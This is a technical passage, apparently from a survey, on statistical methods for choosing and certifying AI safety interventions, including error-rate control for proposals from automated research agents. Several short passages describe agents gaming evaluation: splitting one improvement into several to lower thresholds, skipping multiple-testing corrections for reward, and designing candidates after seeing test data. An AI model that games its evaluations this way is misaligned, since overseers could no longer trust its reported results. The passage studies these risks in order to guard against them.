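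The last rule in the table comes from minimizing the weighted total variance $\sum_i w_i\sigma^2/n_i$, where $w_i$ is how much place $i$ matters and all scores are assumed to have the same variance $\sigma^2$. For a fixed total of samples, the best $n_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{w_i}$, so weights of $1/\text{rank}^2$ lead to sampling in proportion to $1/\text{rank}$. With 16 candidates, the current leader gets 30% of the samples, close to the 31% that the ideal fixed-confidence allocation gives the best candidate in the running example. Unlike halving, whose rounds must be fixed at the start, this rule can be used without knowing the budget in advance, so the evaluator can continue if more money arrives.

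Adaptive rules can also do much worse than equal sampling if items don't come in random order. When Zouhar and colleagues put the easiest items first, top-weighted agreement fell to 0.873 for equal sampling and 0.749 for successive rejects. Systems eliminated early had been scored only on easy items, so their averages were too high compared with those of the remaining systems. Shuffling the items first avoids this problem. Estimating each item's difficulty and correcting for it also helped, raising agreement for successive rejects to 0.912.

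Sequential halving ranks the eliminated candidates poorly, but this doesn't matter to a developer who wants only the best intervention. A developer who wants three finalists for more expensive tests should use successive rejects or sampling by rank, or stop halving while four or more candidates remain and divide the rest of the budget among them.

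## Combining a safety gain with capability limits and rare failures

An intervention that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests may also make it worse at mathematics or at following instructions, so a developer cannot choose by safety score alone. The developer wants the safest candidate among those that stay capable, and may also want evidence that a serious failure is rare enough.

### The best candidate within limits

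Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, give each candidate a true performance score and several further scores, each with a limit. A candidate that meets every limit is *feasible*. The task is to find the feasible candidate with the highest performance, with error probability at most $\delta$. The evaluator chooses which candidate to sample next and also which of its scores to test, as a developer can when safety and capability have separate benchmarks. (*Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (2024) also lets the evaluator choose which attribute of a candidate to sample.)

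The evaluator needs only one reason to reject a candidate, but has to check everything about the winner. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance by which candidate $i$ trails the best feasible candidate, and $g_i$ the size of its worst violation of a limit. Up to constants and logarithms, the costs are

$$\text{rejected candidate: } \min\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},\,\frac{1}{g_i^2}\right) \qquad\quad \text{winner: } \frac{1}{\Delta^2}+\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{1}{g_\ell^2}$$

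For the winner, $\Delta$ is its lead over the next feasible candidate and $g_\ell$ is its distance from limit $\ell$. Only the first term in the minimum applies to a rejected candidate that breaks no limit, and only the second applies to one that outperforms the winner. Cai and Kandasamy prove that the sum of these sample requirements is also a lower bound on the average number of samples.

Suppose the developer in the running example allows a drop of three points on each of three capability benchmarks. Rejecting a candidate that reaches 85% on safety but exceeds a capability limit by 15 points takes 44 units. Rejecting an ineffective candidate that is one point over the limit also takes 44 units, because the evaluator can reject it on safety instead of using 10,000 units to test capability. If the 80% candidate leaves capability unchanged, it takes 400 units on safety and $3/0.03^2$, or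 3,333, on capability, so most of the units go to showing that the winner stays within the capability limits.

The developer has to allow some drop in capability. If the limit were no drop at all, a harmless intervention would sit exactly on the limit, and no amount of data would settle which side it was on.

Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm samples the performance of the leader and its strongest challenger, as LUCB does. If either candidate's feasibility is still uncertain, it also tests the limit that candidate seems most likely to break. Cai and Kandasamy compared the algorithm with simpler plans on three simulated problems, each with five candidates and three limits. The table shows how many samples each plan used relative to their algorithm, averaged over ten runs.

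| The four rivals | Limits first | Performance first | All scores together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform better, but each breaks a limit | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 |
| Feasible, but perform worse | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 |
| A mixture | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 |

Testing in a fixed order takes the fewest samples when the order suits the problem, but three or four times as many when it doesn't. A developer who knows that most interventions don't improve safety has good reason to test safety first.

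*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies a stricter problem, in which the evaluator must stay within the limits while sampling. This requirement suits drug trials better than benchmark tests, where unsafe responses do no harm.

### Requiring evidence on every criterion

To test one candidate with results that stay valid under repeated checking, a developer can compute a separate e-value for each criterion. One e-value measures the evidence against "safety has not improved by the required margin", and another measures the evidence against "the mathematics score has dropped by three points or more". The developer accepts the candidate only if all the e-values are large. This is an *intersection-union test*, in which the null hypothesis is that at least one criterion fails and the alternative is that they all hold.

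Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, combines the e-values by taking the smallest. The proof takes one line. If the null is true, some criterion $j$ fails, and since the minimum can't exceed $E_j$,

$$E\left[\min_k E_k\right] \le E[E_j] \le 1$$

The evaluator can compute the e-values from the same responses, because they can depend on one another in any way. The threshold stays at 20 however many criteria there are. Averaging the e-values would not work, because values of 100 for safety and 0.5 for mathematics average about 50, which exceeds the threshold even though there is no evidence that mathematical ability is intact.

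Requiring a candidate to pass every test reduces power, the chance of accepting a candidate that meets all the criteria. If each of four independent tests has a 90% chance of passing a good candidate, all four pass it only 66% of the time. In Guo's simulated search, some changes improved performance on the benchmark that guided the search but worsened it on a second one. When the procedure tested only the first benchmark, on average 62% of the changes adopted in a run failed to improve performance on both. When it tested both, it adopted no such changes in 5,000 runs, but the share of good candidates accepted fell from 46% to 19% with a similar number of samples.

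### Two kinds of capability gate

Evaluators often accept a candidate unless the data prove that it has lost capability. Chen and colleagues did this in their study of automated alignment researchers. They tested every trained model on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures instruction-following. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on some benchmark lay entirely below the untreated model's.

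The intervals separate only if the scores differ by at least the sum of their half-widths. With 200 items and a pass rate of 65%, each half-width is 6.6 points, so an observed drop of about 13 points can still pass the gate. Chen and colleagues give a figure of roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the gate's tolerance, but together they are hard to attribute to chance. The ten methods share five untreated models, so one baseline that scored high by chance could make two or three methods look harmful at once. If training with each of a model's $k$ methods left its true score unchanged, the baseline would score above all $k$ trained versions with probability $1/(k+1)$. Multiplying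 over the five models gives a probability of 1 in 216 that all ten scores would fall, ignoring ties.

A *non-inferiority* test, a term from clinical trials, puts the burden of proof on the candidate. It accepts the candidate only if the data rule out a drop as large as a stated margin. With a margin of three points, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drop must be below three. To give a harmless candidate a 90% chance of passing, the evaluator needs

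$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,v}{0.03^2}$$

items, where $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on an item. If the models answer separate sets of items and both pass 65%, $v$ is 0.455 and $n$ is about 4,300 for each model. If they answer the same items and get different results on 20% of them, $v$ is 0.2 and $n$ is about 1,900. At 10% it is about 950. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so it could supply any of these.

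The next table gives each gate's chance of passing a candidate on one benchmark if the untreated model scores 65% and the two models get different results on 20% of items.

| True drop | Reject only proven harm, 200 items | Rule out 3 points, 200 items | Rule out 3 points, 1,900 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | over 99.9% | 24% | 90% |
| 3 points | over 99.9% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 points | 99.6% | 1% | under 0.1% |
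| 10 points | 87% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 15 points | 31% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 200 items, neither gate distinguishes well between a harmless candidate and one that loses five points. The first passes nearly all candidates of both kinds, and the second rejects most of both. A developer who tests on fewer items can more easily get a harmful method through the first gate, but will find it harder to get any method through the second.

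Chen and colleagues' choice is reasonable for screening, since they re-ran the gate for every submitted method and wanted it to finish in minutes. But a search that ranks methods by safety alone, and ignores any capability loss the gate allows, may well favour methods that gain safety by losing capability. A developer could keep the lenient gate during the search and then require the few finalists to show non-inferiority on capability. Choosing three points as the limit also involves a judgement about how much capability is worth giving up, which can't be derived from statistics.

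The betting test also works here. The evaluator multiplies the evidence by $1+\lambda(X+0.03)$ after each item, where $X$ is again 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If the models differ on 20% of items and capability is unchanged, the evidence takes about 1,340 items to reach 20 at its average growth rate with a bet of $\lambda = 0.15$. Three benchmarks therefore take about 4,000 items, compared with 115 to confirm a ten-point safety gain.

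Because the tests need such different numbers of items, their order matters a good deal. Suppose that none of the 16 interventions affects capability, and that the evaluator stops testing an intervention for safety after 240 items if no gain has been shown. Testing capability first takes about 68,000 items in all. Testing safety first takes about 19,000, because only the four effective interventions go on to the capability tests.

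Guo measured the benefit of stopping at the first unmet criterion by replaying 600 comparisons between small neural networks on two test conditions. When the procedure tested the second condition only after a candidate had passed the first, it accepted the same good candidates with 56% fewer samples. But the baseline always used its full budget of 1,600 samples, so that figure includes the reduction from ordinary early stopping. Letting the second test use the samples left over from the first raised power slightly, from 64.8% to 67.0%.

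### Failures too rare to count

Averages say little about a failure that happens once in a thousand responses. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent responses is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives the 95% upper bound after a clean run:

$$r \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

3,000 clean responses rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with half the permitted rate, 1 in 2,000, would produce 3,000 clean responses only 22% of the time. Guo's 5,000 simulated runs without a false adoption are likewise consistent with a rate of 6 in 10,000.

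An evaluator who wants a 90% chance of showing that this model fails less than once in 1,000 responses needs about 26,000 responses and has to allow for some failures among them. Wald's test reduces the average to about 15,500. With the same error rates, showing that one model fails at 1 in 2,000 and another at 1 in 1,000 takes about 51,000 responses from each.

The choice of test matters far more here than for ordinary pass rates. Successive elimination with the simple radius would need about 360 million samples of each model to separate those two rates, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of 1/4 when the real variance is at most 1/1,000. The likelihood ratio test that Garivier and Kaufmann proved safe would need about 195,000.

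An intersection-union test can include a limit on rare failures alongside the other criteria. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, the evidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 19,500 responses to reach 20. That is nearly five times as many responses as the safety and capability tests need together, so it makes sense to test this criterion last and only on finalists.

### Steering samples towards failures

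Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives response $x$, $q(x)$ is the probability that the copy does, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

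$$\hat r = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

If the copy is a hundred times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful response, that response counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every response the original can. Its accuracy depends on how closely the copy's failures resemble the original's.

On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, these estimates matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues say that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate around 1 in 10,000, where 500 plain samples would usually contain no failure. The evidence is thinner for rates this low, because their reference was 10,000 plain samples per request, which would contain one failure on average. They note that the reference has wide error bars even at 1 in 1,000, where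 the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no failure.

The saving applies to estimating the failure rate, and it is harder to guarantee an upper bound on that rate with fewer samples. Suppose the evaluator knows that $p(x)/q(x)$ is at most $M$ for every harmful response. The original's failure rate is then at most $M$ times the copy's, so $n$ samples from the copy with no failures bound the original's rate by $3M/n$. A tenfold saving needs $M = 0.1$, so the copy must be at least ten times as likely as the original to give every possible harmful response. Nobody can check that by sampling. If the copy seldom fails in one of the ways that the original does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the evaluator won't be able to tell from the data.

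The method also requires access to the model's weights, and an evaluator comparing 16 candidates would need a suitable altered copy of each. The extra work may still be worthwhile, because rare failures can change which model looks safest. When Angell and colleagues took few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request, it had given them to more.

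A precise failure rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rates for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times without attempting a jailbreak, and estimated failure rates shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from 2 in 10,000 to 45% in the worst rewording. If one prompt in a thousand has an unacceptable failure rate, a set of a thousand new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. An evaluator therefore has to test many prompts and take many samples from each.

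*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) deals with that division of the budget. It aims to predict, for each prompt, a number of responses that the model will probably give before its first unsafe one. To calibrate the predictions, the evaluator samples each prompt repeatedly up to a cut-off. The simplest plan draws the cut-offs at random without regard to the prompt. With an average of 100 samples per prompt, such a cut-off reaches 1,000 only about once in 23,000 draws, so the evaluator can almost never check a prediction of 1,000 safe responses. The few cases that do reach it get enormous weights, and the share of correct predictions can stray from the intended level. The paper's main method instead sets the cut-off according to the prompt, so that the long runs go to the prompts whose predictions need them.

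## Controlling false adoptions across many proposals

Sequential halving returns a winner even when none of the candidates works, so a developer still has to test whether the winner beats the reference model. Suppose an AI agent proposes 150 interventions, none of which has any effect, and the developer tests each one against the reference at the 5% level. On average 7.5 pass, and the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{150}$, or 99.95%.

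False adoptions are still common when some of the interventions work. If 15 of the 150 are effective and the test detects 90% of those, the developer adopts about 13.5 effective interventions and 6.75 ineffective ones, so a third of the adoptions are false. E-processes don't solve this problem on their own, because every new candidate brings another 5% risk of a false adoption.

### Two error rates

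The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false adoption among all the tests. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false adoptions among all adoptions. If the developer makes $R$ adoptions and $V$ of them are false, then

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The maximum in the denominator only prevents division by zero when the developer adopts nothing. The share of adoptions that are false is 0 when there are no false adoptions and at most 1 otherwise, so the FDR can't exceed the FWER. If no candidate works, every adoption is false and the two rates are equal.

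An FDR guarantee suits a developer who wants a shortlist for more expensive tests, where one useless candidate in twenty wastes a little money. A developer who will deploy a single model should control the FWER, because the FDR guarantee covers the shortlist as a whole, and the candidate they pick from it may have a higher chance of being false.

The simplest way to control the FWER for a fixed pool is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error probability $\alpha$ equally among the $K$ candidates. With e-values, the developer adopts a candidate only if its e-value reaches $K/\alpha$. An ineffective candidate reaches this threshold with probability at most $\alpha/K$, so the chance that any of them does is at most $\alpha$. For 150 candidates and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold is 3,000, compared with 20 for a single candidate.

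### The cost of a higher threshold

The higher threshold is practical because evidence grows exponentially, as with SERPANT's correction for pairs of models. In the earlier paired test, where log evidence grew by 0.026 per item on average, the number of items needed depends on pool size as follows.

| Candidates | Threshold | Items to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 115 |
| 16 | 320 | 220 |
| 150 | 3,000 | 306 |
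| 1,500 | 30,000 | 394 |
| 15,000 | 300,000 | 482 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds 88 items per effective candidate, because the cost grows with the logarithm of $K$.

Ineffective candidates never reach the threshold, so the evaluator has to decide when to stop testing them. Giving an effective candidate a 90% chance of passing requires an allowance of roughly 510 items at the higher threshold, compared with 240 at the lower one. If nearly all 150 candidates are ineffective and each uses its full allowance, the correction raises the total from about 36,000 items to about 77,000.

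Adaptive sampling can avoid most of that increase. *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control* (Jamieson and Jain, 2018) presents a method that samples whichever candidate has the highest upper confidence bound among those not yet adopted. It adopts candidates whose lower bounds exceed the reference score by enough to satisfy a multiple-testing rule. The table applies the paper's formulas to 150 candidates, ten of which score ten points above the reference. The formulas leave out constants and very slowly growing factors, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

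| Error rate controlled at 5% | Effective candidates found | Adaptive sampling | Equal sampling, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDR | 95% on average | 15,000 | 40,600 |
| FWER | 95% on average | 18,900 | 40,600 |
| FDR | All ten, with 95% probability | 33,200 | 40,600 |
| FWER | All ten, with 95% probability | 37,200 | 75,200 |

Controlling the FWER instead of the FDR adds only about 4,000 units to the adaptive cost. With $n$ candidates, $k$ of them effective, and a gap of $\Delta$, the two costs in the top rows are

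$$\frac{n}{\Delta^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n-k}{\Delta^2} + \frac{k\ln(n-k)}{\Delta^2}$$

The logarithm multiplies only the term for the $k$ effective candidates, since only they have to reach the higher threshold. Finding every effective candidate takes far more samples, because the evaluator has to sample the 140 ineffective candidates long enough to be sure that none of the ten effective ones is among them.

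Jamieson and Jain assume that the developer knows the reference model's score exactly. They also point out that the evaluator can never declare the search complete, because a candidate might beat the reference by a margin too small to detect. In practice, setting a minimum required gain solves this problem, since the developer doesn't mind missing smaller gains.

### Lower thresholds for a shortlist

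A developer who controls only the FDR can lower the threshold as the shortlist grows. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a procedure for this named e-BH, after the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure that researchers use with p-values. The developer sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value satisfies

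$$e_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

The developer then adopts the top $k$ candidates. Suppose the five highest e-values among 150 candidates are 2,500, 1,800, 1,100, 800 and 300, and the rest are below 20. The thresholds for $k$ from 1 to 5 are 3,000, 1,500, 1,000, 750 and 600. The fourth e-value exceeds its threshold but the fifth doesn't, so the developer adopts four candidates. Under the Bonferroni correction, the developer would have adopted none.

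Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short proof that this works. If the developer adopts $R$ candidates, each has an e-value $E$ of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, which rearranges to $1/R \le \alpha E/K$. Every false adoption adds $1/R$ to the false share. The false share is therefore at most $\alpha/K$ times the sum of the ineffective candidates' e-values. Each of those has an expected value of at most 1, so with $K_0$ ineffective candidates,

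$$\text{FDR} \le \frac{\alpha K_0}{K} \le \alpha$$

Expected values add whether or not the candidates' results are related, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence. The results usually are related, because evaluators compare all the candidates with the same reference model on the same prompts. If the reference does badly on those prompts by chance, all 150 candidates look good at the same time. Wang shows that the worst possible dependence multiplies the error bound of the ordinary BH procedure by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K$. For 150 p-values that factor is 5.6, so a nominal 5% guarantee becomes 28%.

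*A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) extends the e-BH guarantee to e-processes under any sampling rule and any stopping time, so an evaluator can use e-BH with Jamieson and Jain's sampling rule. Jamieson and Jain's own algorithm applies BH to confidence bounds and has to run it at a level of about 0.12% to guarantee an FDR of 5%.

### Proposals that arrive one at a time

The developer can't run e-BH until all the e-values are available, but an automated search has to decide on each candidate before generating the next one, because the agent builds on what it has adopted. The total number of proposals may also be unknown in advance.

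One solution is to choose in advance a sequence of shares $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ that sum to at most 1, and to adopt candidate $t$ if its e-value reaches $1/(\alpha\gamma_t)$. The chances of a false adoption then sum to at most $\alpha$, which controls the FWER. Equal shares over 150 candidates give the Bonferroni threshold. In a search with no fixed end, the shares must shrink. With $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, which sums to 1, the threshold for the 150th candidate is 453,000, and the paired test takes about 498 items instead of 306.

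Foster and Stine proposed a less wasteful scheme, *alpha-investing*, in 2008. The developer starts with a budget of error probability, spends part of it on each test, and earns some back with each adoption. LORD, a later version, lets the threshold depend on how recently the developer adopted something. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses this form of it:

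$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j<t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

Here $W_0$ is the starting budget and $\tau_j$ is the position of the $j$-th adoption. The developer adopts candidate $t$ if its p-value is at most $\alpha_t$. In Sargsyan's worked example, $\alpha$ is 5% and the starting budget is 0.5%, so the first candidate is tested at a level of 0.027%. It passes, which raises the level for the second candidate to 0.247%. The second has a p-value of 4.8%, so it fails, and the level for the third falls to 0.057%.

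SAFFRON, another refinement, uses less of the budget on candidates that are probably effective. It deducts from the budget only when a test's p-value is above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, each deduction is twice the usual amount. An ineffective candidate's p-value is above the cutoff half the time, so its deduction averages out to the usual amount, while an effective candidate rarely causes any deduction.

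LORD's guarantee requires the p-values of ineffective candidates to be independent of the other p-values, which is hard to arrange when candidates share prompts and a reference model. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) introduces e-LOND, a procedure without that requirement.

The threshold follows from asking how much harm one false adoption can do. If the developer has already adopted $R_{t-1}$ candidates and then falsely adopts candidate $t$, the final number of adoptions is at least $R_{t-1}+1$. That mistake therefore adds at most $1/(R_{t-1}+1)$ to the final false share. To keep its expected contribution within $\alpha\gamma_t$, the developer can test candidate $t$ at the level

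$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1}+1)$$

and adopt it if its e-value $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha_t$. The proof resembles the one for e-BH. A false adoption requires $\alpha_t E_t \ge 1$, so candidate $t$ adds at most

$$\frac{\alpha_t E_t}{R_{t-1}+1} = \alpha\,\gamma_t E_t$$

to the false share. The expected value of $E_t$ is at most 1 for an ineffective candidate, and the shares $\gamma_t$ add up to at most 1, so the FDR is at most $\alpha$ after any fixed number of candidates.

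The developer knows the threshold before testing candidate $t$ and can stop as soon as the evidence reaches it. With equal shares over 150 candidates, the threshold falls from 3,000 before the first adoption to 1,500 after one adoption and 300 after nine. In the paired test, the average number of items needed falls from 306 to 280 and then 218. These savings are modest because the number of items grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, which is also why the Bonferroni correction is practical.

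The rule gives an agent an incentive to split one real improvement into several small ones, because each adoption lowers the next threshold and makes it easier for an ineffective proposal to pass later. Requiring a minimum gain limits this, because each part must then exceed that minimum by itself.

Xu and Ramdas compared e-LOND with r-LOND, which controls the FDR for arbitrarily dependent p-values but usually needs the same logarithmic correction as BH. In simulations with 1,000 hypotheses and 200 samples per hypothesis, e-LOND consistently made more true discoveries than r-LOND. e-LOND did worse than a version of LORD that used information about which hypotheses were related, until each hypothesis depended on roughly 150 to 250 neighbours on either side.

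A guarantee that holds under arbitrary dependence covers candidates that share a test set, but not candidates that an agent designs after seeing results on that test set, because their e-values may then have expected values above 1.

### When each adoption changes the search

In most automated searches, an adopted candidate becomes the incumbent, and the agent derives new proposals from it. A false adoption then changes which hypotheses the developer will test later. Guo's *Evidence-Gated Research*, whose rule of taking the smallest e-value across criteria appeared earlier, is a framework for this situation. Each step goes as follows:

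1. The agent proposes a challenger, using anything it has learned so far.
2. The developer freezes the challenger. Data that helped to design it can't count as evidence for it.
3. The developer compares the challenger with the current incumbent on new data, under every test condition declared in advance. Under each condition, the gain has to exceed a margin that the developer has also fixed beforehand.
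4. If the smallest e-value reaches the e-LOND threshold, the challenger becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

If anyone changes the challenger's weights, prompt or settings after seeing the evidence, the changed version counts as a new candidate and needs new data and the next threshold in the sequence.

Guo proves that this procedure keeps the FDR within $\alpha$ under three assumptions. The developer must finalize the challenger before looking at the decision data. If the challenger fails to meet the margin under some condition, each new piece of evidence from that condition must have an expected gain no larger than the margin, given everything seen so far. The developer may decide what to sample next and when to stop based only on data already seen.

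Later tests remain valid even though earlier adoptions determine both the challenger and the incumbent. The proof treats the history up to step $t$ as fixed, which also fixes the two models, so the test is an ordinary comparison between them on new data. If the challenger doesn't meet the requirements, its e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given that history. This is true of every possible history, so the e-LOND argument applies.

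Using the threshold $1/(\alpha\gamma_t)$ instead controls the FWER. In a search with a changing incumbent, this means that with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every adoption improved on its predecessor by more than the margin. After ten adoptions with a one-point margin, the final model would then beat the original by more than ten points under every declared condition. FDR control doesn't guarantee this, because a developer may adopt a harmful change, and a later challenger can then count as a true improvement merely by undoing the damage. A developer who uses e-LOND should therefore also compare the final model with the original on new data.

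### What the closed-loop simulations found

Guo's main simulation is the search described earlier, in which some changes that improved the first benchmark score worsened the second. At each of its 20 steps, the search made 16 random changes to the incumbent, screened each on four observations, and chose one as the challenger. An adoption counted as false if it failed to improve both scores by more than one point. The table gives averages over 5,000 runs.

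| Adoption rule | FDR | Effective challengers adopted | Final score, second benchmark | Samples per challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, first benchmark only | 62.4% | 90.7% | 0.493 | 240 |
| e-LOND, first benchmark only | 62.1% | 46.1% | 0.489 | 222 |
| Average gains, both benchmarks | 3.4% | 86.7% | 0.705 | 240 |
| e-LOND, both, fixed number of samples | 0% | 18.8% | 0.641 | 240 |
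| e-LOND, both, one benchmark after the other | 0% | 19.6% | 0.642 | 146 |
| The same, with saved samples carried over | 0% | 25.1% | 0.657 | 154 |

The first two rows show that correcting for multiplicity does not fix a badly chosen target. e-LOND's guarantee held for the first benchmark, but e-LOND barely changed the FDR for the wider target and halved the share of effective challengers that were adopted.

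The method in the third row, which judged challengers by their average gains on both benchmarks with no error control, produced few false adoptions and a better final score than any version of the framework. Effective changes were evidently common enough in this search that rejecting at least three-quarters of them lowered the final score more than the occasional false adoption did. Strict control makes more sense when effective proposals are rare, or when a false adoption does much more harm than a missed improvement.

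Another simulation covered the extreme case where no challenger was effective. Guo tested each challenger on both benchmarks with a valid anytime test but did not correct for the number of challengers. After 500 challengers, 99.9% of runs contained at least one false adoption. A false-pass rate of only 1.4% per challenger would produce that figure, so a search can be almost certain to adopt an ineffective challenger even when each test's error rate is well below 5%.

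How the procedure spends its error budget also makes a large difference. Guo fed the same e-values to four procedures in searches with 500 challengers, 5% of them effective:

| Procedure | Effective challengers adopted | Observed FDR |
|---|---|---|
| FWER threshold | 41.5% | 0.020% |
| e-LOND | 61.9% | 0.015% |
| e-SAFFRON | 88.8% | 0.055% |
| e-LORD | 89.0% | 0.055% |

The last two procedures adapt SAFFRON and LORD to e-values. e-LOND does poorly here partly because of how it divides its budget among challengers. Guo made $\gamma_t$ proportional to $1/(t\ln^2(t+1))$, which gives about 64% of the budget to the first challenger and 0.0016% to the 500th. Equal shares would have given each challenger 0.2%. A developer who knows roughly how long a search will last would do better to spread the budget more evenly. All four procedures also made far fewer false adoptions than such guarantees usually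 allow, which suggests that they reject many challengers unnecessarily.

The method of generating proposals can matter as much as the adoption rule. In a search over small neural networks that classified images of handwritten digits, the version that carries over saved samples adopted 33% of effective challengers when proposals stayed close to the incumbent and 69% when proposals could come from anywhere in the set of networks. Larger changes probably produce larger gains, which take fewer samples to confirm.

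All of Guo's tests were synthetic or small. The largest used 40,000 artificial examples and 16 small networks, and none involved language-model agents. The theorem doesn't depend on these tests, but they don't measure how often a language-model agent proposes effective changes, which largely determines whether the lost power is worth accepting.

### Certifying a set of settings

Sometimes the requirement is an absolute limit, such as an unsafe-response rate below 2%, and the candidates are settings of a finished model, such as its sampling temperature or the strictness of its safety filter. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) treats this as a multiple-testing problem, an approach called *learn-then-test*. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its true risk exceeds the limit. The developer rejects as many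 of these hypotheses as the evidence allows while controlling the FWER or the FDR, and certifies the settings whose hypotheses were rejected.

With FWER control, all the settings in the certified set meet the limit simultaneously with the stated probability, so the developer can choose among them by cost or speed without another correction. The set may be empty if there is too little data.

*Adaptive learn-then-test* replaces tests on a single batch of data with e-processes, so the evaluator can choose which setting to sample next and stop early. Both versions assume a fixed list of settings, so they suit a final check on a search's results better than the search itself, where the reference and the candidates keep changing.

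### Claims made by language-model agents

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on the related problem of finding patterns in another model's behaviour, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. A false discovery here is a claimed pattern that doesn't exist. Across two text tasks and three image tasks, existing methods that relied on an agent's own judgement had average false discovery rates between about 40% and nearly 100%.

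Madras and colleagues then gave each method half its query budget to propose patterns and used the other half to test them on new queries. They turned each p-value $p$ into an e-value using $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, for a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, and applied e-BH. This brought the average FDR down to around the 10% target but also reduced true discoveries by 36%.

Converting a p-value to an e-value loses some evidence. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, a p-value of 1% becomes an e-value of only 5, and an e-value of 3,000 requires a p-value of about 3 in 100 million. Betting on each item directly is better when a developer can do it.

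This use of e-BH also requires the evaluator to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If the evaluator allows for 150 and the agent tests only 30, the thresholds are five times as high as they need to be, which would require about 62 extra items per candidate in the paired test. Using the actual number afterwards isn't safe, because an agent that stops proposing as soon as one result looks strong will have tested few hypotheses precisely when luck has produced a high e-value.

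Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, lets researchers use the actual number by restricting what the agent sees. In its basic form, the agent learns only which broad range each hypothesis's evidence falls in, and never sees the target model's responses. A small adjustment to the error level accounts for the information the agent still receives. In their experiments, testing of a hypothesis also ended once its e-value reached 50 or after three rounds. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with an FDR guarantee, though the guarantee for the version they used for these tasks fails about 3% of the time.

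These error rates are estimates, because nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours. Madras and colleagues retested each claimed pattern on 100 new queries and estimated the FDR from the resulting p-values. On some tasks, the estimated FDR for methods with e-BH still exceeded 10%, possibly because the agents had worded some claims too vaguely to test properly.

### Making the rules hard to skip

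An agent that writes its own evaluation code can leave out the correction, by mistake or because a higher score earns a reward. In Sargsyan's research software, the agent writes the code that trains a candidate, and a fixed program then runs the statistical test, computes the LORD threshold and updates the error budget. The agent cannot run a test without updating the budget.

In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, testing each at 5% gave an FDR of 41% and found 64% of the real effects. LORD reduced the FDR to 1.1% but found only 29% of the real effects. Sargsyan also wrote a machine-checked proof of LORD's guarantee. For thresholds that respond to earlier adoptions, the proof covers only a weaker version, in which the expected number of false adoptions is at most $\alpha$ times the expected number of adoptions, counting zero adoptions as one.

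Procedures such as LORD can't correct for an invalid test of an individual proposal. When Sargsyan's software used a t-test on overlapping subsets of the same data, three of five proposed improvements to a small classifier had p-values below 0.01% and passed LORD's thresholds. With a valid test on separate data, those three had p-values between 12.5% and 100%, and none passed.

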